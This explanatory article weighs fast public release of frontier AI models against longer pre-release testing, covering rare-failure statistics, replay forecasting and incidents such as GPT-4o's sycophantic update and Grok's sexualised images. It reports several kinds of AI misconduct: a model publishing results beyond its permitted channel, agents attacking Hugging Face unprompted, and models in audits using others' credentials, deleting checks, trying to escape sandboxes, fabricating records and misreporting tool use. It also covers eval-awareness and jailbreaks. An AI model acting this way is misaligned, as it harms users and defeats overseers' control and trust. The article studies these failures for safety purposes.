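# Fast release of frontier AI and the time needed to examine its risks

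## The two positions and the steps that lead to a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, and they bring out stronger ones every few months. Releasing a model means making it available to the general public. Some developers and economists believe that releasing frontier models early and often is the quickest way to learn where they cause harm. Others believe that fast release gives testers too little time and exposes the public to the harms they miss.

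Both sides give safety as their reason, but they disagree about how people find out that a model is dangerous. Learning by use means discovering a harm only because people use the system, while learning by testing means discovering it through examination that does not need a release. The two are hard to compare because nobody sees both outcomes for the same model. A company that releases a model in March cannot also hold it until September and count the harms it avoided. Also, the companies that know the most about these models earn money by releasing them.

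### From training to public use

OpenAI's GPT-4 shows the rough order of the steps. Training gives a model its abilities, and GPT-4's training ended in August 2022. Developers publish a system card (Google calls it a "model card") with a model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI wrote that since training ended it had been evaluating the model, attacking it, and improving both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, about seven months after training ended.

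During those months a developer's own staff and systems may already be using the model, and this internal use can also reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the company's own account of a model it built to work unattended for very long periods and first tried in limited, monitored internal use. The model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. On one task it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

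The planned part of the examination consists of evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, for instance whether it can find security holes in software. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The developer's staff do both. Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research or the British government's AI Security Institute, may then run their own tests. A tester's testing window is the time between their first access to the model and its release. GPT-4's seven months ran from the end of training to release, and an outsider's window can be far shorter.

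Some models next go through a limited release, in which only selected outside users get access, either before a full release or instead of one. In 2026, for example, OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026), after officials judged the model's capabilities similar to those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic. The line between limited and full release is not always sharp, and Google has offered models labeled "experimental" to the public.

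After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, what harm it does and whether the safeguards hold. What the developer can do about a bad finding depends on how it released the model. A release is reversible if the developer can withdraw it and stop the harm once it learns of it. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, as Fortune reported, and then restored access. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. A developer can also lose control of a model by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023),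 the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

### The case for fast release

OpenAI has argued for learning by use longer and more explicitly than any other developer. It calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and using what it learns from each one to make the next safer. The history begins in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. The others followed in May (355 million), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion). According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staged the release to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

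OpenAI used the time to have GPT-2 studied. By August, four research groups were studying the unreleased full-size model as well as the public one, and in November OpenAI published what it had found. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and this small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest one. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but three months earlier OpenAI had said that a working system would likely need at least 99.9% accuracy. The company also tested the model for biases, and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

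Only the last finding depended on watching the public use the model. The others came from surveys, experiments and probes that researchers can also run on an unreleased model, so GPT-2 is at least as good an example of learning from tests as of learning from public use.

It also shows how little a single company can control by delaying a release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had also replicated it and planned to publish his copy. Other developers had released larger models before the staging ended, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete test case. Nine months is not obviously a long time, either. There is no standard interval between stages, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*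 says that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

By 2022 OpenAI was making stronger claims for learning through deployment. It held in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In 2023 it also argued for release on the grounds that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people who have used the tools can better help decide how to use them.

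OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the company's current doctrine, which starts from a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. That made it sensible to treat each current system with more caution than its apparent power warranted, which is how the company now explains its handling of GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, what people learn from one model carries over to the next and society experiences the changes gradually, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

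The argument holds only if each new model differs little from the last. If the difference is large, experience with the old model is a poor guide to the new one, and the first users are unprepared for its dangers. OpenAI concedes some of this. It says that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that some future model may be too risky for general release, in which case the company might limit access to trusted users or controlled settings.

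Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the case for early release with fewer reservations. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as the use of ChatGPT to develop biological weapons, he said that the risks were real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn", as Keegan reported in *Altman* (2025). He also recalled releasing the first ChatGPT even though staff told him it was not ready. Economists have since built formal models in which early release can be the better choice because use yields information.

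By July 2026 OpenAI's wording had shifted a little. It argued in its account of the long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must pair tests with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is a good argument for letting some people use a model before its developer trusts the test results, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone, since in this case a small, monitored group inside the company was enough to reveal the failures.

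Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, objected instead to where the doctrine places the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he read the text as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. That accusation has some merit, because staged release and iterative deployment are hard to tell apart as methods. In both, the developer releases a little, studies the effects, and releases more. They differ in what the developer does by default while the evidence is thin.

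### The case for longer examination

Demands for more time are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. Some people want to slow development, meaning the training of more capable models. Others want to delay release and say less about what a company does internally.

The best-known early demand was to pause development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for an "immediate pause" of six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (ITPro, *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*). More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian in 2023 that executives had continued work because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

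Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the demand that bears most directly on release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) contrasts the slowness of politics with the speed of AI and calls for binding rules. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test each frontier model before release in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. If a model falls short of high safety standards, he thinks the government should have its release "blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). This would reverse the burden of proof that Brundage complained about, because the developer would have to show that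 the model is safe enough, and a lack of evidence would count against release.

In July 2026 the debate returned to development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder notes that they call for neither a stop nor a pause. They mention model releases only in passing, as something that others already monitor.

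OpenAI, which has made the most explicit case for shipping, did not oppose them. Altman said the company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he had also said developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden". A developer can consistently want slower gains in capability and still want each model in public hands soon after it exists.

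In September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any instruction to do so. He thinks the pause of 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time, so the extra months would not have been useful. He believes researchers could use the time well now, and that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

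Under his plan, each company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek wider agreements. He defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with third parties confirming that they have done so. This does not mean halting training, and it covers release as well as development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more time for testing and evaluation among the benefits he expects.

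Two months later, in the follow-up *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full stop to development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law combining testing and auditing with speed limits on AI that improves itself. The blogger thezvi, who wants more caution, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful operation can make the risks small.

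Elon Musk made the clearest distinction between the two kinds of demand. He said in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability or in time between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Withholding release also protects people only from harms that come through public access, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by models that were still being tested.

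### Four questions of fact

Suppose a new model can do a particular harm and its developer does not yet know. Whether release is a sensible way to find out depends on four questions. Does the harm appear in use? Does anyone notice it quickly? Can the developer undo the release? Would testing have found it? Fast release looks best when the first three answers are yes and the last is no. When the answers are reversed, release exposes the public to a harm that testing would have found.

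The first question is harder to answer than it looks, because harm can occur in use without anyone noticing. OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Its finding is consistent with no misuse, but also with misuse that went unnoticed because readers took the output for human writing.

How quickly a developer needs to catch a problem depends on how fast the damage grows. If it takes two weeks to notice a rise in spam, the delay allows two weeks of extra spam. Altman's answer is harder to defend for biological weapons, the example put to him, because the first clear sign of danger once a model is in use might be an attack.

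Switching off a model doesn't fully undo its release, because other people may already have what it produced. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. The method was a better way of training a small language model and hurt nobody, but a recipe for something dangerous would have spread in the same way.

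The fourth question is what would have happened under a different schedule, so people can rarely answer it by looking at what did happen. OpenAI's tests at the time missed the long-running model's failures, which supports the view that use reveals problems that tests miss. Yet the company then built tests from those failures and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. With more months, testers might have thought of such tests in advance. Or perhaps nobody had imagined that a model would behave this way, in which case extra months of the old tests would not have found the failures.

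## Why wide use exposes harms that tests miss

A frontier model can pass all of its developer's tests and still cause harm in public use. The public has far more conversations with a model than testers do, so failures too rare to appear in testing will appear in use. People also use models in ways that nobody thought to test. Those who favour learning by testing reply that tests can be made to resemble use, and since 2025 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have measured how well this works.

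### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run N independent test conversations. The chance that none of them produces a harmful answer is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to e^(−pN). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%, which happens when pN is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The testers therefore need about 3/p conversations, which is 300 for a failure that occurs once in 100 and 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000.

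Testers who run N conversations and see no failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that a failure with a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. So if 100,000 test prompts produce no failures, testers can be confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If the public has a billion conversations a week with the model, a rate at that limit would mean 30,000 failures a week, and the testers can't tell whether the real number is close to that, far lower, or zero.

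Many tests are much smaller than this. Sets of test prompts typically contain hundreds to thousands of items, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), while models in public use answer billions of queries a day. In the same example, a thousand test prompts without a failure would still allow for up to 3 million failures a week. To lower that limit to one failure a week, testers would need 3 billion conversations without a failure, as many as the public has in three weeks.

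A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in the 100,000 test prompts. It has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 million conversations, which take about five hours in public use at a billion conversations a week, though it may take much longer for anyone to notice. The developer wouldn't need to release the model to everyone to expose the failure, because with access for one user in a hundred, the model would reach 30 million conversations in three weeks.

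Testers can also find rare failures with far fewer conversations by choosing their prompts deliberately. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure comes entirely from one kind of request, which makes up one conversation in 100,000. Then one in every 100 of those conversations goes wrong, and testers who know to try that kind of request need about 300 conversations instead of 30 million. This is why red-teaming finds more failures than random prompts do. But red-teaming is a poor guide to how common those failures will be. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can turn up failures too rare ever to happen in practice, and can miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place.

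Learning from use still requires a failure to happen to somebody at least once. That is acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but if it is help with biological weapons, the danger raised with Altman, the five hours in the example would not be reassuring.

### Uses that nobody thought to test

The 3/p rule applies only when test conversations are drawn from the same mix as real ones. If the tests leave out a certain kind of request, adding more requests of other kinds won't show how the model handles it.

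The standard example is OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3, a text generator that it opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had expected people to use its models for influence operations, such as misleading political content, and for writing malware, so it built its rules and detection systems around those risks. In its 2022 account of the lessons it had learned, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies.

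OpenAI had also misjudged one of its safeguards. Influence operations had previously involved people writing long articles by hand, so the company limited the length of text its models could produce. When it let a small number of customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. Existing academic tests were little help because they often used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those of real users, and they left out types of text that OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company built its own measures and filters instead.

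This is good evidence that developers are bad at guessing how people will misuse a model. It is weaker evidence about the influence operations because, as with GPT-2, OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. OpenAI was also surprised by how common some kinds of misuse were, even though it had foreseen them. Most of these lessons came from a limited release, because GPT-3 began as a private beta and OpenAI had only recently ended the waiting list when it published its account.

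Even a test that covers the right request examines only part of the path to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that path into five steps: someone develops a capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use succeeds, and its success leads to further damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to sensitive files. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state. A tester can check whether the model will write the emails, but not whether the staff will fall for them, because that depends on their training and the company's security, which the tester doesn't see.

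A red team works for a limited time, but after release, people who misuse a model can keep adjusting their prompts in response to what it does. Bernardi and colleagues note that users can get round many safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to do this), and that a small team with a copy of the weights can often remove safeguards cheaply.

Links to other systems add further variety. When a model works as an agent, it searches the web, edits files and runs programs, and any of these actions can have unexpected results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a single coding task can involve hundreds of such steps, and that models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. Tests in which the tools always work will not reveal this misbehavior.

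Other harms build up over months or across a whole society, and may not appear as a failure in any single conversation. In 2022, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may help each person who publishes the text but make public information worse overall. Bernardi and colleagues discuss the possibility that people gradually lose control by leaving more and more decisions to AI. Testing can't easily reveal these effects, because they exist only when many people use the models. Even then they are hard to see, because someone has to separate what AI changed from what would have changed anyway. OpenAI admitted that its studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

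### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model's answers vary at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Testers usually try each prompt once and record a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a prompt produces the dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. This probability can be much higher for some prompts than for others, even if all of them passed when tried once.

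Much of the danger in wide use comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers needed to predict how bad the worst prompt gets as the number of prompts grows. In a test of 1,000 prompts, they can see the worst one in 100 and the worst one in 1,000, and they use these to estimate the worst one in 100,000. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, they assume that the score exceeded by one prompt in n rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

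The researchers checked their forecasts using requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers treated between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and tens of thousands of others as public use. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how often models with different standing instructions would choose, in multiple-choice questions, to seek power or avoid being shut down. Those predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

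A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could then mean anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. When the researchers predicted the worst prompt across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts fell within that margin, and the average error was a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a developer overconfident. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially bad, because many small chances add up.

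The largest extrapolations by Jones and colleagues covered a factor of about a thousand. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion conversations would take a factor of a million. They think the method would extend that far, but they haven't shown it. They also drew the test prompts and the "public" prompts from the same source, so the experiment accounts for the larger number of prompts in public use but not their greater variety. A developer would still need test prompts that resemble real use, which Jones and colleagues suggest taking from past usage or a small beta test.

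### Replaying real conversations on a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays old conversations on a model it hasn't released yet. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in public use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. It randomly samples recent conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades the replies for known kinds. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave once released. After release, it grades real GPT-5.4 conversations in the same way and compares the result with the forecast.

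Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model came out. Their predictions for the earlier models were entirely retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI warns that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

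The researchers compared replay with prompts that OpenAI already used for its system cards and had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Both methods could make a prediction in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while the older prompts did so in 7, barely better than chance.

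However, Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would beat a much cruder forecast, which simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. They attribute this partly to how similar the two models were. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay came closer for 8. That is a small number of cases, but they are the ones where a developer most needs a warning.

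The researchers' largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this to the user as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet the same behaviour provides the best evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later audited a replay for that model and concluded that the audit would have revealed it before release. This evidence comes from a single case, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period.

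To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since users' requests were unchanged, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. Most of the large errors did. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the copy, but they can't control how people will use a new model. However, the GPT-5 models were closely related. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that replay would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do, which is also where OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is weakest.

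Agents are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. Another model was then shown a real session and an imitation and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

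OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a week. A million replayed conversations would probably not contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming for rare and severe dangers. Replay also produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't follow a harm that develops between a user and a model over many weeks. However, models rarely recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage.

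Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. That is a small loss of accuracy for conversations two to three years old, and outsiders could use them to check a developer's claims about ordinary chat. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for other kinds.

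### Fixed tests, observation and audits

In December 2026 OpenAI published an overview of how it combines such methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. (Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend.)

Fixed tests let a developer compare one model with the next and check that a repaired fault hasn't returned. They cover only known risks in selected settings, the news site RBC-Ukraine reported, and their scores can misstate those risks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan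 cuándo los evalúan* (2026), and the real cases came from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, possibly because they guessed wrongly what it was testing. The real cases matched the test only approximately, but a developer who relied on the test alone would have thought these models more dangerous than they were.

Observation can reveal faults that nobody has listed. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then check whether the model did something wrong. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. This method works for harms that upset the user, but it can miss others, such as when the model writes good spam for a spammer.

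In an adversarial audit, AI agents with a large amount of computing power search for failures in another model. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that stood in their way, trying to leave a sealed-off environment to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user. These are serious failures, but as with red-teaming, an audit's findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and they don't show how often the failures occur in use.

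OpenAI lists replay under observation rather than fixed tests, which makes sense because every replayed conversation began with somebody using an earlier model. A company that had never let anyone use a model would have no conversations to replay. The conversations in WildChat also came from people using earlier models, in this case older ChatGPT models offered to them for free.

A company can learn about a new model without releasing it quickly, because people go on using the old model and their fresh conversations can be used to test the new one. A delay of some months therefore does little to weaken this method. It works less well when the new model can do something its predecessors could not, since the old conversations will contain few requests for it. Somebody then has to use the new ability first, but it need not be the public. OpenAI used its own employees' sessions for its trial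 with coding agents.

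## How quickly harms were noticed and repaired after release

A developer learns about a harm from public use only if somebody notices it and traces it to the model. The harm keeps happening to other people until the developer repairs the model. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much harm to expect before then.

### A rough estimate of the cost

Suppose people use a model N times a week and a fraction p of those uses goes wrong. If users report each failure with probability r, the first report comes after an average of 1/r failures, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. If the repair then takes T weeks, another NpT failures happen in that time. The expected number of failures before the repair is complete is therefore about 1/r + NpT.

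If a model is used a billion times a week and fails once in every million uses, it fails 1,000 times a week. If users report 1% of failures, the first report comes after about 100 failures, or about 17 hours. If the repair then takes two weeks, another 2,000 failures occur in that time, so about 95% of the 2,100 failures happen after the developer has heard of the problem. Finishing the repair in one week would prevent 1,000 failures, while persuading users to report ten times as many would prevent only 90.

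In this example, waiting for a report takes longer than the two-week repair whenever users report fewer than one failure in 2,000. If they report only one in 100,000, the developer can expect almost two years and 100,000 failures to pass before the first report.

The estimate is probably too low for most real cases. It treats the first report as enough to reveal the problem, but a company that receives all kinds of complaints may need many similar ones before anyone notices a pattern. If 50 reports are needed, the first term grows from 100 failures to 5,000. The estimate also keeps N and p fixed, although people who discover a harmful use of a model often tell others about it. And it counts every failure equally, however serious.

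### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used in ChatGPT, and the new version told users what they wanted to hear. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

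According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted only about five days, but it could have exposed a very large number of people, since OpenAI's first statement put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

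Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's prepared tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results despite its testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

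Supporters of fast release can cite much of this case as evidence for their view. The fault was common enough for users to notice it within days, and OpenAI could still return to the old version. The company promised that behavioural faults could block a release even when the only evidence was a tester's impression, and that it would sometimes try new versions first on users who volunteered. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded afterwards that no release is really small.

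However, testers had given the first warning before the release. OpenAI had also already tried learning from use on a small scale, through A/B tests, but the results were misleading because people enjoy flattery and approved of the flattering model. OpenAI believes that the fault came partly from training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It looked at the same kind of rating in the A/B tests, so the user approval that had probably helped to cause the fault also helped to hide it.

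OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, or a rule that testers' doubts could stop a release. More time for the same tests would probably not have prevented the release of a sycophantic model.

### Chatbots and users in crisis

A model that agrees too readily is most dangerous to people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality, because it can encourage self-harm or strengthen a delusion. These harms have taken far longer than five days to repair.

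The problem did not begin with a single faulty update. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. By the spring of 2025, its pre-release checks included questions about suicide and health. It had also studied how people use ChatGPT emotionally, partly in a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. A user of its forum collected links to this research in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). But in its account of the flattering update, OpenAI conceded that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It also wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Lawsuits from 2025 onwards brought some of the worst cases to public attention.

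A developer can't count on hearing about this kind of harm quickly. A user with a delusion has little reason to complain about a model that agrees with it, and OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens might miss that user too. A suicidal user may tell nobody, and relatives may find the conversations only later, if at all. Relatives who do find them must still work out whether the model made things worse, because people also have such crises without chatbots. The reporting rate r may therefore be very low, in which case most of the harm happens before anyone reports it.

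Some of the harm is visible on Reddit, a large collection of online forums. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,393 posts about severe mental-health crises and self-harm connected with AI between January 2025 and June 2026. That is about ten a day, or 1% of the posts about AI harms collected for the paper. Another 19,100 posts were about addiction to AI or dependence on it. These figures can't be converted into a number of people, because one person may post many times, most people affected probably never post, and some posts describe fears or somebody else's experience.

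Repair is also difficult because withdrawing a model to protect some users may hurt others who have become attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and began to withdraw GPT-4o, users protested and the company briefly brought the old model back. It retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with distinct personalities, introduced age restrictions for under-18s in October 2025. Rowe and colleagues found surges of posts from grieving users around all of these changes. Over the whole period, they counted 8,477 posts about the loss of an AI companion, more than about severe crises, though people may find this kind of grief easier to write about in public.

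One argument for learning from public use is that a few weeks of testing would not have shown how months of daily conversation affect a vulnerable person, and probably wouldn't have shown how many people would ask a chatbot for personal advice. But learning this from the public was slow, and restoring an old model cannot help someone who has already died. OpenAI also knew enough about the risk to study it, and could have made those studies part of its release checks without waiting for wider use.

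### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok and built it into his social network, X. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on the platform, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some people used it to remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs. Others asked Grok's account on X to do this, and it posted the results publicly.

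On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. An estimate with a fixed N leaves out this kind of growth.

Because the images were public, people noticed them almost at once. By 3 January a post on Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, as Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). X's spokesperson put the responsibility on users, and TechSpot quotes the company's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image generation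 to paying users. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothing. The editing button had been available for about three weeks by then.

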